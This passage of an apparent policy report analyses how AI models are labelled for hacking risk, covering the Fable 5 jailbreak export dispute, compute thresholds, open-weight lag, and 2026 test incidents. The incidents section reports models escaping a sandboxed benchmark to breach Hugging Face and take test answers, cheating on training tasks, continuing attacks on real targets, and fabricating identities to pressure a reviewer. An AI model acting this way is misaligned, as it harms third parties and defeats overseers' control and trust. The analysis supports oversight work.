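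Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and once helped renegotiate international export controls on hacking software, so she knows both the technical and the legal side. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), although Anthropic did choose her as a reviewer. She confirmed that the tasks were routine, which makes the comparison believable, but she does not describe repeating Anthropic's tests on the weaker models to verify the results.

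On June 14 a group of security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. More than 100 people signed, including some from Adobe and Nvidia. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they also argued that people could reproduce the reported findings with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi.

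The signers used these models in their work, so their view of what other models can do is useful evidence. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is not independent evidence about what the jailbreak exposed. The claim that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" is also much better supported for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Anthropic disagreed with its defenders when it brought Fable 5 back, writing that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

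The government seems to have reasoned that because the model was powerful, any jailbreak of it was dangerous. The signers nearly made the opposite mistake by treating the ordinary results of one jailbreak as evidence that the model itself was ordinary.

### The government's case

Officials have published no technical assessment of the jailbreak, so their case comes from interviews, posts and testimony. A White House official told Politico that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, disputed that the jailbreak was minor. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

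Another official told Axios that other companies' models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That is a reason to restrict the underlying model, but it doesn't answer the claim that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. Supporters of the order also stress foreign access. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) quotes officials who feared that military-intelligence users in China or Russia could deploy the models. The institute also points out that the order named two models rather than a level of ability, so it would not have covered a more capable successor.

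In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. He also said there had been no interagency review and the law didn't require one. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

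The government had better reasons for concern than Amazon's report alone. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous work within days. The other companies that called the White House may also have found something different from what Amazon reported, but what they said isn't public. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with weaker models only on the tasks in Amazon's report.

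Officials had good reason to act fast after hearing that Mythos could find vulnerabilities in classified systems within hours, but they could have quickly checked whether public models could do the same tasks. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that GPT-5.5 and other public models had the same level of capability. The government could have tested this before it issued the order or over the following weekend. If it did, it has not released the results.

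Some critics of the order took the danger of AI hacking very seriously. Warner, who had publicized the classified tests, told CyberScoop that restricting exports of leading AI models might sometimes be justified. He thought such decisions needed a transparent, risk-based process and that the administration had done the opposite.

### The terms of the settlement

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also interrupt harmless programming work more often. Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that keep defenders from finding bugs.

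Anthropic also promised to give government officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

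The settlement doesn't show which side was right about the jailbreak. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). This wording suggests the danger had fallen, but Anthropic maintains the jailbreak had never exposed anything unusual. If Anthropic is right, the new classifier made almost no difference to attackers, who could already get the same help elsewhere. The promises about early access and information sharing may matter more, because they could help officials judge the next report before they act on it.

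The government kept the option of using export controls again. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### A score for the severity of a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. This version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors set the level by adding up a jailbreak's scores on four criteria. They can raise the level if the total seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

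The table applies the criteria to the jailbreak in Amazon's report.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help that goes well beyond existing tools and speeds up even experts | None on the reported tasks, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | Several vulnerabilities, but only one exploit demonstration |
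| Ease of weaponization | Little effort or skill with AI needed to produce a working attack | Fairly low, since Moussouris reported several manual steps |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Low at first because Amazon reported it privately, then higher as public accounts appeared |

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first criterion, capability gain, is rated CJS-0, the lowest category, however easy it is to find or use. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that led the government to restrict two models belongs in this category. If the technique could also find flaws that weaker models miss, its capability gain would be above zero and the other three criteria would count.

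Starting with capability gain makes sense, because a jailbreak that offers only what free tools already provide does little harm. But Anthropic proposed the scale after its dispute with the government, and the rule leads to the conclusion the company had already argued for. The result also depends on which tasks assessors choose, and a dangerous jailbreak could score zero if they test only easy flaws.

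CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposed a different plan four days before Anthropic first outlined its own. Under the CNAS plan, CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations on it, and run the same attack on models from across the industry. The company whose product is at stake would then not be the one making the comparison, and the variations might show whether a technique can do more than its discoverers tried. CNAS would also score how well a jailbreak keeps working over long autonomous tasks, which Anthropic's criteria don't measure separately. This matters for hacking because a real attack usually takes many steps.

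Anthropic's scale measures how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools available on the day of the assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have scored high, but one that did so today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Jailbreaks of Fable 5 will therefore tend to score lower as other models catch up, even while attackers as a group become more capable. The scale can help officials decide how urgently to respond to one jailbreak, but a run of low scores would not mean that AI hacking had become less dangerous.

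## Evidence from trends: training-compute labels and the spread of capabilities

Some laws designate AI models before anyone can test them, based on training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The threshold stays fixed while AI improves, so these labels become less accurate in ways that outsiders can measure.

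### Why laws count computation

Among models built at about the same time and with similar methods, those with more training compute are usually more capable. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces the use of compute in policy to research on scaling laws, which found that language models improve predictably as developers increase model size, training data and compute together. Other researchers reported that some abilities appear suddenly in large models, which made it seem natural for governments to set a compute threshold.

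Compute is also convenient for regulators. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, calls it "easy to count and hard to fake". Companies reserve chips well before a large training run, so they can estimate its total compute before they start. Capability tests, such as virology exams, have to wait until the model exists.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, also uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. It explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but the most suitable one at present.

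### The EU presumption and how to contest it

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to do so.

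A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider should estimate total training compute to within 30% before the main training run, so the notice may arrive months before the model is finished.

The provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception, and it has the burden of proof. It might submit benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is still in training. But the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to remove the label, because it considers that a model with high-impact capabilities still poses the risk the safeguards are meant to reduce. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

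The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The compute presumption is therefore a precautionary designation. It requires no evidence that the particular model can do anything dangerous, and to rebut it, the provider has to show that the model can't match the leading models.

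### Higher thresholds in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, above which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York later adopted the same number.

| Law | Threshold | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can designate models below it | In force |
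| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None based on revenue | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The same revenue test | Signed in amended form in March 2026 |

A tenfold difference in the compute threshold greatly changes how many models it covers. Rijo cites Epoch AI's count of 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and writes that far fewer were above 10^26.

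The revenue test spares small companies some paperwork, but it is unrelated to a model's capabilities. In California only large developers must publish a safety framework, so a start-up could train an equally capable model without publishing one. The federal "covered frontier model" designation of 2026 relies on classified hacking tests instead of compute.

### A worked example

For many language models, a simple rule gives the approximate training compute:

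training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is there because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters. Meta had trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

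The model's training compute is more than three times the EU threshold but about a third of the American one. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California does not count it as a frontier model.

Llama 3.1 405B was close to the best models when it came out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a single index of benchmark results and found that it was 71 days behind the best closed model at launch. Closed models had thus reached its level by mid-May 2024, more than two and a half years before December 2026.

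Much smaller models have since caught up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that the best models that run on a consumer graphics card matched leading models within a year or less. If that still holds, the best such model today performs about as well as the leading models of late 2025, which came out roughly a year and a half after Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI measured general knowledge, reasoning and user preferences, so this doesn't show that the small models are equally good at hacking or biology.

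A model small enough to run on a high-end consumer card can easily stay below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Such a card can hold about 40 billion parameters in compressed form. One small model in the Commission's guidelines was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is unusually many. Training a 40-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Later reinforcement learning also counts and could push some models over the threshold. Even so, the EU can easily presume that an old model is risky without presuming the same of a smaller, better one.

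### The falling price of a given score

The cost of running AI at a given level of performance has also fallen quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% each quarter, which is about a 13-fold fall per year.

In the best-known example from this research, the price fell much faster than average. In January 2025, an early model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). That is a roughly 725-fold fall, whereas a rate of 13-fold a year would give about 47-fold over 18 months.

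Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but 3.23-fold on another. All these estimates show a fall, but the 13-fold figure is an average over certain tests and may not apply to a particular dangerous capability.

In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, a price many criminals can already afford. If this cost also fell 13-fold in a year, an exploit would cost about $77, but nobody has shown that it will. Starting from a published fix is also much easier than finding an unknown flaw.

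The economist Tabarrok argues that competition from open models is less threatening than it looks because the leading companies' models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of capability. This is a good point about business, but it matters less for misuse, because a company can block dangerous requests to its closed model but not to an open one that people have downloaded.

### How far open-weight models lag

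Raschka's index provides the most recent estimate of how quickly open-weight models catch up overall. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag depends partly on when someone measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on November 4. The lag then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out.

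Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The table compares this with other estimates.

| Date | Ability | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | 3 months | Epoch AI |
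| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General | About 3 months | Raschka |

These estimates use different tests, so the table doesn't show whether the gap in hacking grew between July and October.

AISI's results suggest that open-weight models catch up more slowly on long attacks than on single skills. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. The US government's CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out.

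Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to the leading models than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train toward a public test, and its answers can leak into their training data. The three-month figure is therefore probably the low end of a plausible range.

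These lags suggest that a company restricting a closed model because of its hacking ability has a head start of about half a year. GLM-5.3 scored about as well as closed models did in March or April 2026, around when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The estimate isn't precise enough to show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of the trend.

The head start is longer if measured from when a company first has the capability. Raschka points out that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. So a government that tests unreleased models may have more time to prepare than the public comparisons suggest.

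### Old models with labels and new models without them

As models improve, the EU threshold covers a growing number of ordinary ones. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. A label that covers both Llama 3.1 405B and the newest leading model doesn't help officials decide which to examine first.

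Providers will also face new duties for some old models long after those models stop being exceptional. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, will be three years old by then.

The provider of Llama 3.1 405B would have a good argument for an exemption, because the Commission interprets "the most advanced models" as a standard that rises over time, and the model no longer meets it. But the label doesn't expire automatically, so the provider has to make the case and the Commission has to accept it.

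The opposite problem, capable models that stay below the threshold, is more serious for security. Developers can make a small model much better by distilling a larger one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's total need not include the compute used to train the larger one, though it does include the compute used to generate private training data. Any label on the larger model doesn't carry over to the smaller one.

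Fine-tuning creates a similar gap. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites research in which a team removed the safety training of an earlier Llama model for under $200.

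Specialized systems may need very little compute. Gupta and Reddie note that the Ukrainian military runs models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware. They also describe a Chinese-origin dataset for training a system to recognize radar and missile components on US and allied warships. These examples show that a system can be militarily useful far below any compute threshold, but they aren't evidence that a small general-purpose model could help a novice make a virus or attack a company's network.

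The EU can designate a small model that turns out to be dangerous, but only after someone notices the danger. If the model's weights are already public, designation can impose duties on the provider but does not recall existing copies. The American testing framework apparently leaves out open-weight models.

### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for compute thresholds is that regulators can use them to decide which training runs to ask about before the resulting models can do any harm. A developer can calculate a run's compute in an afternoon. Tests of dangerous capabilities are more accurate, but they require a model that is at least partly trained.

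Toh and Jain would place a model in a stricter category if its training compute is high, but wouldn't exempt a model just because its compute is low. They would also move a model up based on benchmark results or tests of dangerous capabilities, and would give these tests the most weight in deciding which models belong in the top category.

Many false alarms are acceptable in a first filter if they create little extra work. The EU doesn't ban models for exceeding its threshold, and a provider that already tests its models carefully may have little more to do. Misses are acceptable only if regulators also look below the threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission do that, but how well this works depends on how many small models the Commission and its scientific panel examine.

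Gupta and Reddie are more skeptical of compute thresholds, arguing that officials can easily renegotiate them for commercial reasons when the law never specifies the harm it is meant to prevent. They cite a US export framework from January 2025 that used compute to decide which models to restrict. Within four months, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework, mainly citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie would instead base controls on regularly updated tests of AI capabilities. Those tests would be a better basis for a final decision, but they wouldn't give regulators the same early notice.

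### Which way to move the threshold

The AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and lets it add benchmarks. Experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026, but Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 in October, according to Rijo.

Anyone updating the threshold would first have to decide what it is for. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models should rise as companies use more compute, while one meant to identify every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for an ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026. A threshold that low would cover even one of the Commission's examples, a model with only one billion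 parameters that took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

The Commission's interpretation of "high-impact capabilities" favors raising the threshold, because it compares each model with the current leaders. This makes sense for finding new risks, which will probably appear first in the most advanced models. But a model that can help a novice make a virus does not become safer when better models are released. A higher threshold would remove the label from many ordinary models and from any older model that was still dangerous. The Commission could avoid this by raising the compute threshold for early notice while using a fixed capability test to decide which models remain labeled.

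## Evidence from incidents and forecasts: warnings that came too late or too low

Tests can give a dangerous model too low a label, and compute thresholds can leave it unlabeled. These misses are hard to count because no one announces them. Some possible misses came to light in the summer of 2026, when models under test reached the systems of real organizations. Developers found several of these cases only by reviewing old records.

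### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent had been running on OpenAI's models. The models had been taking ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark, in an environment without direct internet access. They got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face and took test answers from its production database. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers and made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests so it could measure their full ability.

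One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had labeled High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. OpenAI wrote in the system card that Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but had been unable to attack hardened targets from start to finish without help. Soon afterwards, Sol took part in an attack on a real company, which made the label look too low.

However, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, attributes the incident primarily to a different model, an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI described the prototype as even more capable than Sol, and it had no publicly known label, so it is a better candidate for a miss. A label would have mattered even without a release, because OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for Critical models during development.

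It is debatable whether the prototype met the Critical threshold. Breaking into one company doesn't show that a model can write exploits for many hardened systems, which is one way to qualify. The break-in comes closer to the other way, a new kind of attack on hardened targets, but qualifying would depend on whether Hugging Face's systems were hardened and how much the prototype did alone.

Later evidence suggests that High was the right label for Sol. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models, which OpenAI rates Critical, took over the network in every completed run, but Sol never did. OpenAI also kept the High label for the version of Sol it released in August.

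OpenAI's agents had begun behaving this way more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop. CSIS cites a timeline in which models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks and exploited flaws in shared systems to cheat. After the cheating caused an outage, OpenAI discovered it, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. OpenAI later concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A better capability label might have led to tighter controls, but it would not have explained why the models kept cheating.

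### Incidents at Anthropic and outside testers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. The two organizations Anthropic had been able to contact by then had not noticed the access. In August, Anthropic found another incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

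The table lists the main incidents disclosed that summer. Anthropic has no formal hacking threshold, so it could not give its models a label like OpenAI's High.

| Disclosed | Model | Hacking label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI research prototype, with GPT-5.6 Sol | None publicly known for the prototype; High for Sol | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 30 | Claude Opus 4.7 | None | Took login details and reached several hundred rows of a company's data |
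| July 30 | Claude Mythos 5 | No formal label, but restricted to trusted partners | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems |
| July 30 | Anthropic research model | None publicly known | Broke into one company's application, then stopped |
| August 4 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by AISI | As above | Took 19 unsanctioned actions, with no known harm |
| August 4 | Unnamed OpenAI models, tested by Irregular | Unknown | Broke into a real website |

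The July 30 incidents are poor evidence of exceptional hacking skill. Claude used basic techniques, and it had internet access only because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. OpenAI (2026) said its incident at Irregular also resulted from a misconfiguration and a basic security weakness. Google and Meta models reached real systems that summer too. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the models got in by simple means in most of the summer's cases. A model can evidently do damage while well below the level a company would call Critical.

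Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. This explanation fits some of the models better than others. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet but explained them away. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real in all four of its runs and didn't stop in any of them.

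AISI's incident involved more deception. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking exercise, in which the institute had deliberately given seven models internet access and turned off their classifiers. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI wrote that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

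Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. This comparison is less reliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could lead to others.

AISI partly blamed its own test design. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, although other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI also could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Anthropic correctly replied that there was "no evidence here of an escape from a secure environment" (quoted in eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*), but this doesn't address the deception.

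All these models were running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic says the protections on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in the company's own incidents. If so, the incidents are evidence of what the models can do and of the risk to people near a test, but much weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer could get from them.

### Why tests can understate a model

A failed test shows only that a model did not succeed with the instructions, tools, time and money it had. OpenAI acknowledged this limit when it introduced Sol, writing that the model had not built a complete exploit for Chromium or Firefox "under the conditions tested", and that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

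Weak prompting is one reason tests can underestimate a model's capabilities. Differences in how testers set up the search probably explain why one security company got Claude Opus 4.6 to find the old OpenBSD flaw and another could not. Testers may also have an unfinished version of the model, as they did for the early Mythos Preview results.

A small budget can have the same effect. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took over Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network, in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. If AISI had stopped each run at $200, at least six of those runs would have counted as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, succeeded in all 12 runs at a median cost of $168, so at least half of its runs would have succeeded within the same limit.

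Better tools can improve an existing model's results long after its developer has tested it. This matters most for long tasks, where one error can ruin the whole attempt. Suppose an attack has 30 steps. A model that completes each step 95% of the time will finish the attack in about 21% of attempts. If a new tool catches some of its mistakes and raises the rate for each step to 99%, the model will finish in about 74%. A model that seemed unreliable when tested could therefore become dangerous months later without any new training.

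Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities. Zero Energy had no security staff to respond to an intruder, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", which is a fair description of how well the models can attack this kind of network, but they might succeed less often against a company that responds to intruders.

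### The rise in attacks since September

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that leading AI models could transform hacking within months rather than years. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but Martin wrote on September 22 that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Anyone judging the warning at that point might have called it a false alarm.

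Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers had adopted software tools originally meant for testing an organization's own defenses, which direct AI agents to look for weaknesses and exploit them. Organizations in several sectors had reported such attacks. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

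These reports cannot confirm or refute the label on a particular model. An organization may be able to identify the tool used to attack it, but the same tool can often run on many models. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events, much better evidence than a typical victim will have, and still did not know whose model had broken in until OpenAI came forward.

The NCSC says attackers used cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. An open-weight model can run on the attacker's own computers, so no developer has a record of the attack. A reseller might provide access to a model labeled High or Critical, but the buyer's name would not appear on the developer's account. Open-weight models were about half a year behind in hacking, so by autumn anyone could download models roughly as good as the leading ones from the spring. This timing is consistent with the capability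 spreading from labeled models to unlabeled ones, but it is only weak evidence that the spread caused the attacks.

The NCSC also found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave the typical attacker no fundamentally new capability. But the agents worked faster, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. The agency thought standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

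Even familiar attacks can do much more harm when they take little effort to carry out. Suppose one organization in 200 has left a password or key exposed. A person who can check 20 organizations a month will find one about every ten months, but an AI agent that uses the same known method to check 2,000 a month will find about ten every month.

The NCSC's account seems much closer to OpenAI's High threshold, which covers models that help attackers scale up, than to Critical. Someone who heeded only the Critical warnings might have prepared for the wrong attacks by buying protection against rare exploits while leaving old passwords in place.

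In November the head of the NCSC predicted that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). Unlike OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, this prediction has a deadline, so people will be able to check it.

### Forecasts that were too low

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

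Todd himself predicted faster progress than most forecasters. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The table gives other examples from his review.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
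| Length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| An unsolved mathematics problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | AI solution announced in September 2026 |

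Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he was unsure whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate seen since 2024, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% may be part of a pattern of repeated doubling rather than steady two-point gains. After four more steps, doubling would give 64%, while two-point gains would give 12%. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, but the two patterns are easy to confuse while scores are low.

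Todd chose which forecasts to review, and he had some interest in the result because he had argued in 2025 that very powerful AI might arrive by 2030. But he published his misses alongside his successes, and the largest errors are too big to depend much on his selection. A more important limitation is that the forecasts described above concerned mathematics, programming and revenue, not weapons or hacking. They give a general reason to expect labels to lag behind models, but they don't measure how far any particular label is wrong.

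### Low forecasts of scores, high forecasts of effects

Many of the forecasts that underestimated AI progress did not underestimate its practical effects. Superforecasters expected AI to double novices' success in the biology laboratory trial, but it made no significant difference. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, even though AI had advanced faster than they predicted.

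Bolder predictions about work have often failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had recorded outcomes for five prominent forecasts by September. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The 20% success rate means little because the sample is tiny and the site deliberately picks attention-grabbing predictions. Still, the results suggest that people who predict dramatic effects often get the timing wrong.

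These errors can occur together because a forecast of practical effects depends on both how capable the model will be and how much that capability will change what people achieve. A forecaster can underestimate the first and overestimate the second. Tests usually measure tasks that a model can do alone and that have clear answers. In practice, a project also needs materials, permission, skilled workers or customers, and the slowest of these can delay the whole project.

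CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Writing the protocol is one step, and the laboratory trial showed how many others can fail. A forecaster who knew only the protocol result would probably expect far better results from the laboratory trial than it produced.

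A model's test scores are likely to be closer to its real-world effects in hacking than in biology, because an attacker can do nearly everything on a computer and the model can often check whether an attack worked. A biological weapon requires supplies and laboratory work that no model can provide through chat. A high score is therefore a more urgent warning in cybersecurity than in biology, although a biological attack could do far more harm.

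## How much weight a designation should carry in a decision

A company or government can respond to a label by adding safeguards, limiting who may use the model, withdrawing it or doing nothing. The label is evidence only about how likely the model is to have the capability. The best choice also depends on how much harm the capability would add, how much of that harm a measure would prevent, and what downsides the measure would have.

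### A worked example

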